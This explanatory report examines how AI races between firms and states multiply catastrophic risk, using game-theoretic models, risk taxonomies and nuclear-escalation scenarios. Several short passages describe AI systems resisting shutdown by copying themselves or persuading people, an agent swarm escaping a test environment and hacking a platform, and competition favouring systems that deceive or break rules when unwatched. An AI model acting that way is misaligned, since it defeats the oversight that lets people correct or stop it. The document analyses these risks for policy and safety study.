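# How competition between AI developers raises catastrophic risk

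## What an AI race is and what it means to multiply a risk

An AI race is a competition in which firms or states gain from reaching a level of AI capability before their rivals. In late 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. A company that gets ahead can win customers, hire the best researchers and set the industry's standards. The US government wants economic and military superiority over China. China would gain the same from a lead of its own, though Gul thinks it cares more about practical applications and spreading AI through its economy.

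Many researchers believe this competition makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely at once. Testing that belief requires clear definitions, because people use "race", "risk" and "accident" in more than one way.

### What counts as a race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition than the one above. On this definition, an actor races if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI faster than anyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A race must also have a finishing line, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race. The only finishing line the paper accepts is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. An actor racing in this sense gives priority to avoiding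 rules or voluntary limits that slow its own work, and to slowing down its competitors.

By that standard there may be no race yet. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think one had begun, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are still doubtful. They see no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before the United States does. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government fully committed to racing would not do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing toward other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. In October 2026 International Business Times' *OpenAI vs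 Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that none of the four American companies had defined what winning would mean.

The looser definition is more useful for thinking about catastrophe. A firm that fears losing customers next quarter has a reason to cut a safety test short, even if its managers have never thought about world domination. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the position of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would have accepted a slower pace if the other did too, but neither wanted to slow down alone, and both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Gul notes that Chinese firms compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals.

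Race intensity is how strongly competition rewards speed over caution. It differs from the rate of AI progress, because cheaper chips could speed up progress without any rivalry, and two firms could compete fiercely while neither makes progress.

### Catastrophes and the routes to them

Published thresholds for "catastrophe" differ a good deal, so two probabilities of "AI catastrophe" may refer to quite different events. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at 100 million deaths, or something of comparable moral weight. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, set it at about a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people. They reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers.

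A catastrophe pathway is a route by which AI could cause mass harm. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do damage, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Martin cites a September 2026 report from Anthropic about users in unnamed countries who tried to use its Claude models for research that could help build bioweapons.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can begin with a poorly chosen reward. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to score well on it without doing what they intended. This need not be a disaster, because developers who notice the problem can retrain the system or switch it off.

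Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. Rendall and colleagues explain why people might fail to switch off a system much cleverer than its makers. Being switched off would defeat almost any aim the system had, so it would have reason to copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. In a milder case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology", but people could still intervene, so this was not loss of control in the full sense.

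An accident is unintended harm caused by error, missing information or poor testing. Grey and Segerie give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. During a training run, a coding slip reversed the sign on the reward, so the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the run had finished. The slip was an accident, but the resulting model had an aim its developers did not want, so the case also fits the definition of misalignment. Older writing defines accidents more broadly. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) counts all harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which includes most of what people now call misalignment.

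### Causes and conditions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that discussions of misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm, at the person who abused the system or the system that failed. They compare this to asking which skier set off an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep, because on a steep enough slope someone will eventually trigger an avalanche.

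Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The disabled brake was a cause of the death, while the pressure on the engineers was a condition that made such a decision more likely. We can't tell from one crash how much more likely, because we would need to know how often engineers make the same choice without that pressure.

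A risk multiplier is a condition that causes no harm by itself but makes harm through other pathways more likely. An AI race is one such condition. Competition kills nobody directly, just as smoking appears on few death certificates although it raises the rates of both heart disease and lung cancer. Grey and Segerie prefer the term "risk amplifier". *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry that draws on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, applies the same idea to the worst outcomes and includes its opposite, a "security factor" that makes them less likely.

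Sources classify the AI race differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing among the factors that worsen other risks, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the AI race a main heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which compares several such lists, finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. The choice still matters when adding up risk estimates. If competitive pressure already explains part of the estimates for misuse and accidents, adding a separate estimate for the race counts the same danger twice. For a similar reason, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at risks and rejects the question of what share of AI risk is structural.

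### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, without a race, the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2 percent from misuse, 3 percent from loss of control and 1 percent from accident. These figures are made up to show the arithmetic. If the pathways are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.941, which leaves about a 5.9 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Now suppose that racing doubles each figure.

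| | No race | Race doubles each pathway | Race, with the largest pathway halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Loss of control | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Accident | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| At least one catastrophe | 5.9% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

Halving the risk from loss of control, the largest pathway, while the race continues lowers the total from 11.6 to 8.7 percent. Ending the race, and with it the doubling of risk, lowers the total to 5.9 percent, about the same as eliminating the loss-of-control pathway entirely while the race continues. This is why the multiplier idea appeals to people who work on policy. But the calculation leaves out how hard each remedy would be, and ending a race between two superpowers may be much harder than halving one technical risk.

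The example also assumes that one multiplier applies to every pathway, which could easily be wrong. If racing instead tripled loss of control, to 9 percent, and left misuse and accidents unchanged, the total would be 11.7 percent, almost the same as before. But halving the largest pathway would now bring the total down to 7.3 percent. Someone who knew only the totals could not tell the two cases apart, and would not know whether to work on the race or on loss of control.

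It is also doubtful that the risks are independent. If the smaller catastrophes happened only when the largest one did, the total would be 3 percent without the race and 6 percent with it. If no two could occur together, the totals would be 6 and 12 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that one risk may rise as another falls. Learning that AI is unlikely to seize power for itself could be a reason to worry more about misuse, since a system that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a malicious one.

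A real event can also belong to more than one row. Thieves might steal a badly aligned model, use it for a cyberattack and then be unable to stop it, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Summing the rows therefore overstates the total.

The most important assumption is that the multiplier is above 1. Defenders of racing argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, and that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. If these benefits were large enough to halve the risk from each pathway, the total in the example would fall to 3 percent. Racing could also have almost no effect on risk where other rules are strong. Drug companies compete hard to be first to market, but Grey and Segerie find that they rarely race to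 the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse approval and courts can award damages. Grey and Segerie think AI developers face little threat of either. The multiplier may therefore depend as much on regulation as on rivalry.

A race can also add new pathways to catastrophe, instead of multiplying risks that already exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has an incentive to attack first. Without a contest for that advantage, the risk is close to zero, so multiplying it would not account for the danger the race creates.

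High starting probabilities cause a different problem, because a 60 percent chance cannot double. The usual solution is to multiply the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Doubling a constant hazard raises a 2 percent chance to just under 4 percent over the same period, and a 60 percent chance to 84 percent. The apparent size of the multiplier still depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models racing against a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor. Assuming a 75 percent danger at full speed, catastrophe is about thirteen times as likely under racing as under the common rule. Assuming 25 percent, it is between six and seven times as likely.

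### Four channels and four views

If racing raises risk, it must do so through the actions of people at companies and in governments. Researchers mostly point to four such actions.

- Less testing. One company shortens its safety checks to release sooner, and the others follow so as not to lose ground. In Grey and Segerie's account all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like, while their positions relative to one another hardly change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a point about time: if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.
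- Early deployment. Firms release systems with known weaknesses, or build them into important services before anyone has learned to manage the failures. Grey and Segerie's precedent is automated trading, which spread through financial markets before adequate circuit breakers existed and contributed to flash crashes.
- Weaker security. Protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run it, takes time and money that a hurried firm may prefer to spend on the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop a determined and well-resourced state.
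- Faster spread. Dangerous abilities reach more people, sooner, through theft, through open-weight models that anyone may download, or through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that if the models that spread can help with AI research, more groups can work at the frontier, which makes a coordinated pause harder.

How much each channel matters is an empirical question, and people who accept all four can still disagree about the race. One view is that racing multiplies every risk, so easing competition would do more good than fixing any single danger. Another is that the race is its own category of risk, because it could lead to war or a gradual handover of decisions to machines even if no one misused AI and no system were misaligned. A third is that the effect of competition is overstated, because companies that sell unsafe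 products also risk losing customers, being sued and damaging their reputations. A fourth is that falling behind is worse than racing, because an authoritarian state that reached the most powerful AI first could use it to dominate everyone else.

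## The case that racing raises every risk at once

The view that racing multiplies every risk rests on how the costs and benefits of safety are divided. A developer that spends three more months testing a model bears the whole cost of the delay, but if the tests prevent a catastrophe, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, including the developer's rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure costs a company $100 million and lowers the expected damage from catastrophes by $1 billion, of which $50 million would have fallen on the company. The measure is worth ten times its cost to the world, but a company that considers only its own finances will reject it. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone in a group would gain if they all contributed, but nobody gains by contributing alone.

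Part of the shortfall would exist without a race, since a monopolist could also ignore damage to outsiders. Competition makes it larger in two ways. A firm that delays loses more, because customers and investors may move to a rival in the meantime. Caution also protects a firm less, because a careful firm can still suffer from a catastrophe that a careless one causes.

A firm that cuts safety work to keep up with rivals weakens its defences against misuse, accidents and loss of control together, because many safety measures guard against more than one of these. Testing a model before release may reveal that it will help someone make a pathogen, or that it deceives its users. Monitoring AI agents can catch a criminal's cyberattack or an agent acting against its instructions. Security that keeps thieves away from a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.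 But some measures guard against only one risk, such as filters that block questions about dangerous viruses, and a hurried firm might keep those and cut others.

### A model of teams cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the rivalry, in which n teams each try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, so taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

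Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race and skimping gains little.

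The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. This is not an equilibrium, because a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5 percent of the time and raise its expected payoff to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.595). Its rival's expected payoff would drop to 0.405, which gives the rival a reason to cut safety too.

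The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that dropped to 0.4 would expect 0.238, and one that went back up to 0.6 would expect 0.243, so neither can do better by changing its level alone. Each expects half of what it would have if both had stayed safe.

The same reasoning applies to any number of teams. Suppose every team chooses safety level s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε.

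- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching an equally safe rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- The team already wins 1/n of the time, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous.

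Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which would be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These amounts are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level, but going higher would give the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With μ = 1, the average gap between the top two teams is one third when there are two teams and one sixth when there are five. With e = 1, the average risk is therefore about 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

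Armstrong and colleagues also solve an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones are more careful, with s = c/(en − e + 1) up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Capability range μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
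| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the numbers themselves, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows what values of e or μ describe real developers. Halving enmity removes the risk when two teams know neither team's capability, and lowers it from 67 to 42 percent when they know both. Knowing more never lowers the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, additional teams make it less likely that a weak team that skimped on safety will win.

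The model also represents safety as a single quantity and disaster as a single event. It shows why teams reduce safety, but it cannot show that doing so raises the risks of misuse, accidents and loss of control alike. That depends on how much of the safety work done in practice reduces more than one of these risks.

### Luck, losers and laggards

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead treat the race as a lottery in which a better score improves the odds of winning. They call the strength of this link "decisiveness", or m. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 65 percent chance of beating a single rival. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100 percent, as in the 2013 model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous,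 because cutting corners improves the odds more.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When rivals learn one another's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are almost level and start cutting safety. An earlier draft of the study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, in which public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer. It is at least as safe as either for developers to know no one's capabilities, including their own, but real developers know too much about themselves for that to be possible.

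Whether a small lead in resources decides the AI race depends on how progress happens. If adding computing power to known methods is enough, such a lead may settle the outcome. If researchers still have to find the right algorithm, luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that unpredictable progress, though it often worries people, could make the competition safer.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. A company can lose the race and still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital. This change adds the free-riding of the collective-action argument, which the 2013 model leaves out. When total safety is a weighted average of the winner's and losers' safety, each team bears the full competitive disadvantage of its precautions but controls only part of the risk. For two teams without information in a fully decisive race, with e and μ both 1,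 the draft's formula gives a 75 percent risk if both teams' safety counts equally, compared with 50 percent if only the winner's does.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands well. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

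The danger can rise or fall when the state that is behind catches up. If that state doesn't greatly mind losing, or its technology is too poor to win, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up and both sides start to deploy. If it strongly fears losing and its inferior technology might still work, it deploys at once despite the risk. The danger then falls as it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, but one slightly behind may see that cutting a corner is the only way to win.

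This differs from the 2013 model with public information, in which the smallest gap is always the most dangerous. The world could become safer if China closes the gap with the United States or if the United States pulls further ahead, depending on how much each side fears losing. Stafford and colleagues warn against general advice to narrow or widen the gap and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, as in the other two, more enmity never makes a race safer.

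Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some physicists were still worried at the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute part of the decision to test to American fear of a German bomb. That fear helps explain why the project moved so fast, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Habits and organisations formed during a race may lead people to keep taking risks after the rival has dropped out, and none of these models includes that effect.

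### Racing towards a loss

Executives might not slow down even if they thought their own product could kill them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

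In the model, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI, after accounting for the risk, turns from positive to negative once the market exceeds a critical size, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that stays out of the market would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else.

In a made-up example, success is worth 1 to the firm that builds AGI first, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and AGI has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe whoever builds it. The expected value of winning is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI and would get 0. If its rivals will build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out can expect −2, so it prefers to race.

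If the harm from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 100, the payoffs fall to −19.2 for racing and −20 for not racing, but racing is still better by 0.8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when to deploy. Because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, it cancels out of each one's decision, so making it larger does not deter any of them.

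The cancellation works only if a firm's entry leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. If joining the race raised that probability from 20 to 30 percent in the original example, a guaranteed win would be worth −2.3, and staying out would be better. A firm that believes its haste makes everyone else hurry therefore has a selfish reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states and likewise finds that when the risk is high enough, a state does best to pause even while its rival races. Below that level, fear of the rival's first-mover advantage can drive both into a race they expect to end badly.

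Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on danger reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to take precautions as well as move quickly. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms.

### What changes when the assumptions do

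The basic models assume a single winner, but sharing the prize weakens the incentive to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a promise, made in advance, to share extreme profits from AI. In theory, the promise can bring complete safety and leave every firm better off, as long as no clear leader has emerged. In the 2013 model, two teams without information and with an enmity of e = 1 would go from a 50 percent risk to none if they bound themselves to give the loser a third of the prize. The loser would then get half as much as the winner, which has the same effect as halving enmity. The winning firm would still have to keep the promise once it knew it had won.

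*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages lead to premature deployment. It also finds that firms can wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' experiments, which may be the danger when moving first brings little advantage.

The prediction that firms must race is weaker when they choose repeatedly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is less attractive than a one-off game suggests, because one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms that can observe and respond to each other's moves can hold back out of self-interest when the risk is high enough. Higher stakes and more rivals may still make restraint harder, but with repeated choices a race to the bottom is only one possible outcome.

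A regulator could change the result more directly by requiring both teams in the worked example to choose a safety level of at least 0.9. Both would choose exactly 0.9, the risk would fall from 50 to 10 percent, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article. The calculation assumes that the regulator can measure safety. If it can measure only some kinds of safety, competitors still have a reason to cut the others.

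Customers also punish some failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, since frequent failures make a product worse. The same competition leads them to neglect research on rare catastrophes, because the benefits come later than the next product release. A company that cuts this research may look just as safe to its customers until a catastrophe happens. Racing may therefore raise the risk of mass harm while making everyday errors rarer, which seriously limits the claim that it raises every risk.

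Safety work does not always slow a developer down. Making an AI system follow instructions more reliably, for example, can both reduce accidents and win customers. If each unit of safety reduced performance by only half a unit in the 2013 model, two teams with no information would choose complete safety even at e = 1, though five teams would still face a 60 percent risk. The model applies best to precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as delaying a release to look for rare dangers, because nothing offsets the lost speed.

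Making a technology safer can raise the total risk when racers choose what to deploy. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster each time is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both can hold back until they understand the technology better. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total risk by leading them to stop waiting. Once both states would deploy at full strength anyway, further improvements reduce the risk.

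## The case for racing as a risk category of its own

In the multiplier argument, racing does harm only by making something else go wrong, such as a theft or a malfunction. Some researchers think it can also lead to catastrophe by itself. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the non-profit Center for AI Safety sort the dangers into malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They attribute malicious use to intentional causes, organizational risks to accidental ones, rogue AIs to causes internal to the technology, and the AI race to "environmental/structural" causes, meaning the pressure that rivals put on one another.

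*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines the race category as cases where "competitive environments compel actors to deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to AIs". Deploying unsafe systems is familiar corner-cutting. Ceding control is a different problem, because people can hand over too many decisions even to a safe and obedient system.

### What the category contains

In military competition, autonomous weapons make war easier for leaders to start because fewer of their own soldiers die. AI could also help attackers hide, so that the victim of a cyberattack retaliates against the wrong country. But Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about speed. AI systems can process battlefield information faster than officers can, so an army that adopts them speeds up the fighting, and officers on both sides then have to delegate more decisions to AI to keep up. The result could be a "flash war",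 named after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. Share prices soon recovered, but rebuilding destroyed cities would take far longer.

Commercial competition could lead to a similar handover without violence. A company that replaces staff with cheaper and faster AI can undercut one that doesn't, so both end up doing it. Over the years, people lose the skills to do the work or even to check it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this enfeeblement.

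Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition acts on AI systems as natural selection acts on animals. Selection needs variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction. AI has all three, since many developers build different systems, successful systems become the basis for new ones, and some systems spread faster than others. A system that will break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never will, so it may win more business. The researchers call a trait "selfish" if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, even when the system has no bad intentions.

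Selection can increase the market share of firms that rely on AI even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that let AI set their prices and choose their suppliers, and these firms grow by 10 percent a year. The other half comes from firms where people make these decisions, and these grow by 5 percent a year. After 20 years the first group produces 72 percent of the output.

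### A war that neither side wants

The best argument for a separate category is that some of these harms could happen even if everybody behaved reasonably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways in 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. *What we're missing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI is likely to cause dangerous upheaval even if developers make it safe and people use it responsibly.

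A modern version might involve two nuclear-armed states that have no wish to attack each other. New missiles have cut the warning time before an attack, and each state must decide whether to let a computer launch a counterattack without human approval. The following numbers are invented. An automated system has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a war over a false alarm, whereas people would catch any false alarm in time. Commanders also believe that a state relying on people, facing an automated rival, has an extra 2 percent chance each year of losing its forces in a surprise attack. One state's commanders would then see these yearly risks of disaster:

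| | Rival relies on people | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| This state relies on people | 0% | 3% |
| This state automates | 1% | 2% |

Both states are safest if neither automates. But automating always adds 1 percentage point of risk from the state's own false alarms and removes 2 points if the rival has automated, so it looks worthwhile to any commander who thinks the rival has more likely than not automated. This can happen even if the fear of a surprise attack is completely mistaken.

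Suppose one state tests an automated interceptor, which only shoots down incoming missiles. The other state can't tell from its satellites whether the same computers also control a counterattack. Its commanders put the chance at 60 percent and automate their own counterattack. The first state finds out and does the same. If either state alone now went back to relying on people, its risk would rise from 2 to 3 percent a year. Years later, a sensor in one country mistakes a rocket test for an attack, and its system launches missiles. The other country's system correctly detects those missiles and fires back. The war is over before anyone has traced the original error. At 2 percent a year, the chance of such a war within 20 years is about 33 percent.

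Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, described the same motive. He expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A person also caught the error in a real case in 1983. A Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on to his superiors.

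### Causes and outcomes in one list

Critics of the four-category scheme reply that racing comes earlier in the chain of events than the other three categories. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues themselves, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone uses it to cause harm. That one event belongs under the race, organizational risks and malicious use. This is like listing the causes of house fires as arson, faulty wiring and landlords who are short of money, when the lack of money causes fires through the faulty wiring.

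A defender could answer that a list of causes doesn't need to be tidy if each cause calls for its own remedy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use almost the same four headings: "autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure, and competitive deployment". They argue that these risks, though they interact, start in different ways, may need different safeguards and shouldn't be merged into one equation.

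Most other schemes separate competitive pressure from the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take a "structural perspective", asking how AI technologies "will both shape and be shaped by" their often competitive environments. AI shapes the environment when it makes a nuclear arsenal easier to destroy, which could by itself cause a war. The environment shapes AI when commercial pressure leads engineers to switch off a car's emergency brake. Only the first would support a separate category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean the perspective to add to thinking about misuse and accidents, so one event can be an accident and also have structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes "would have vague boundaries".

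Toby Ord's "risk factors" and Grey and Segerie's "risk amplifiers" also describe the pressure and leave the harm to other categories, which for Grey and Segerie are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They list enfeeblement as a systemic risk, separately from the competition that drives it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs for more than 30 countries and international organisations, also separates racing from its categories of risk. It divides the risks into "malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks". It discusses racing in the chapter on managing risks, under the "Market failures" heading "Competition intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs", and treats competition as a reason why the risks are hard to manage.

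The MIT AI Risk Repository is less consistent. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists, classified both by cause and by effect. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists "Competitive dynamics" as number 6.4 in the classification by effect, next to "Governance failure". Yet Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", which makes it a cause. Some entries under 6.4 do describe effects. One, copied on the AI threat database PromptRiskDB, concerns cases where "geopolitical instabilities result from the race to develop AI", as opposed to harm from using AI.

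### Holding the other dangers fixed

One way to settle the dispute is to compare a world with an AI race to an otherwise identical world without one, assuming that misuse, misalignment and accidents are rare in both. If catastrophe is still clearly more likely in the racing world, racing is a danger in its own right. Statisticians call this kind of effect a controlled direct effect, the part of a cause's influence that remains when the intermediate steps are held constant. Nobody can run this experiment, but we can check whether each scenario in which racing leads to catastrophe could still happen under these assumptions.

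| Scenario | Does it still lead to catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Terrorists steal a model from a company that neglected security | No, because the model gives them little help |
| A hidden cyberattack leads the victim to retaliate against the wrong country | No, because the first attack is misuse |
| Competition favours systems that deceive people and resist shutdown | No, because such systems are misaligned |
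| A false alarm starts a war between automated armed forces | Rarely |
| A state strikes first because AI has made its weapons easy to find | Yes, if AI really can find them |
| A state attacks to stop its rival from winning the AI race | Yes |
| People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Possibly |

In the false-alarm scenario, racing mostly multiplies the danger from a malfunction, though by a very large factor, since a person could have stopped the same malfunction. This is surprising because automated war is the standard example of a disaster that nobody intends. Hendrycks and colleagues' version also begins with a malfunction. If the chance of a false alarm in the example fell from 1 percent a year to 0.01 percent, the risk with both states automated would fall from 2 percent to 0.02 percent a year, or 0.4 percent over 20 years. Greater reliability would also make automating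 more tempting, because a commander would now automate if they believed there was more than a 0.5 percent chance that the rival had. The competition would become fiercer but much less dangerous. However, armed forces face opponents who try to fool their sensors, so false alarms may never become that rare.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could lead to nuclear war even if every system works properly and does what its owner wants, and none is used in the fighting. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at tracking missiles and submarines, an attacker might destroy most of them at once. Suppose a state would suffer no damage in peace, 100 units if it were attacked first, and 60 if it attacked first, because some enemy weapons would survive and hit back. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60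 percent. If better tracking lowers the damage from attacking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

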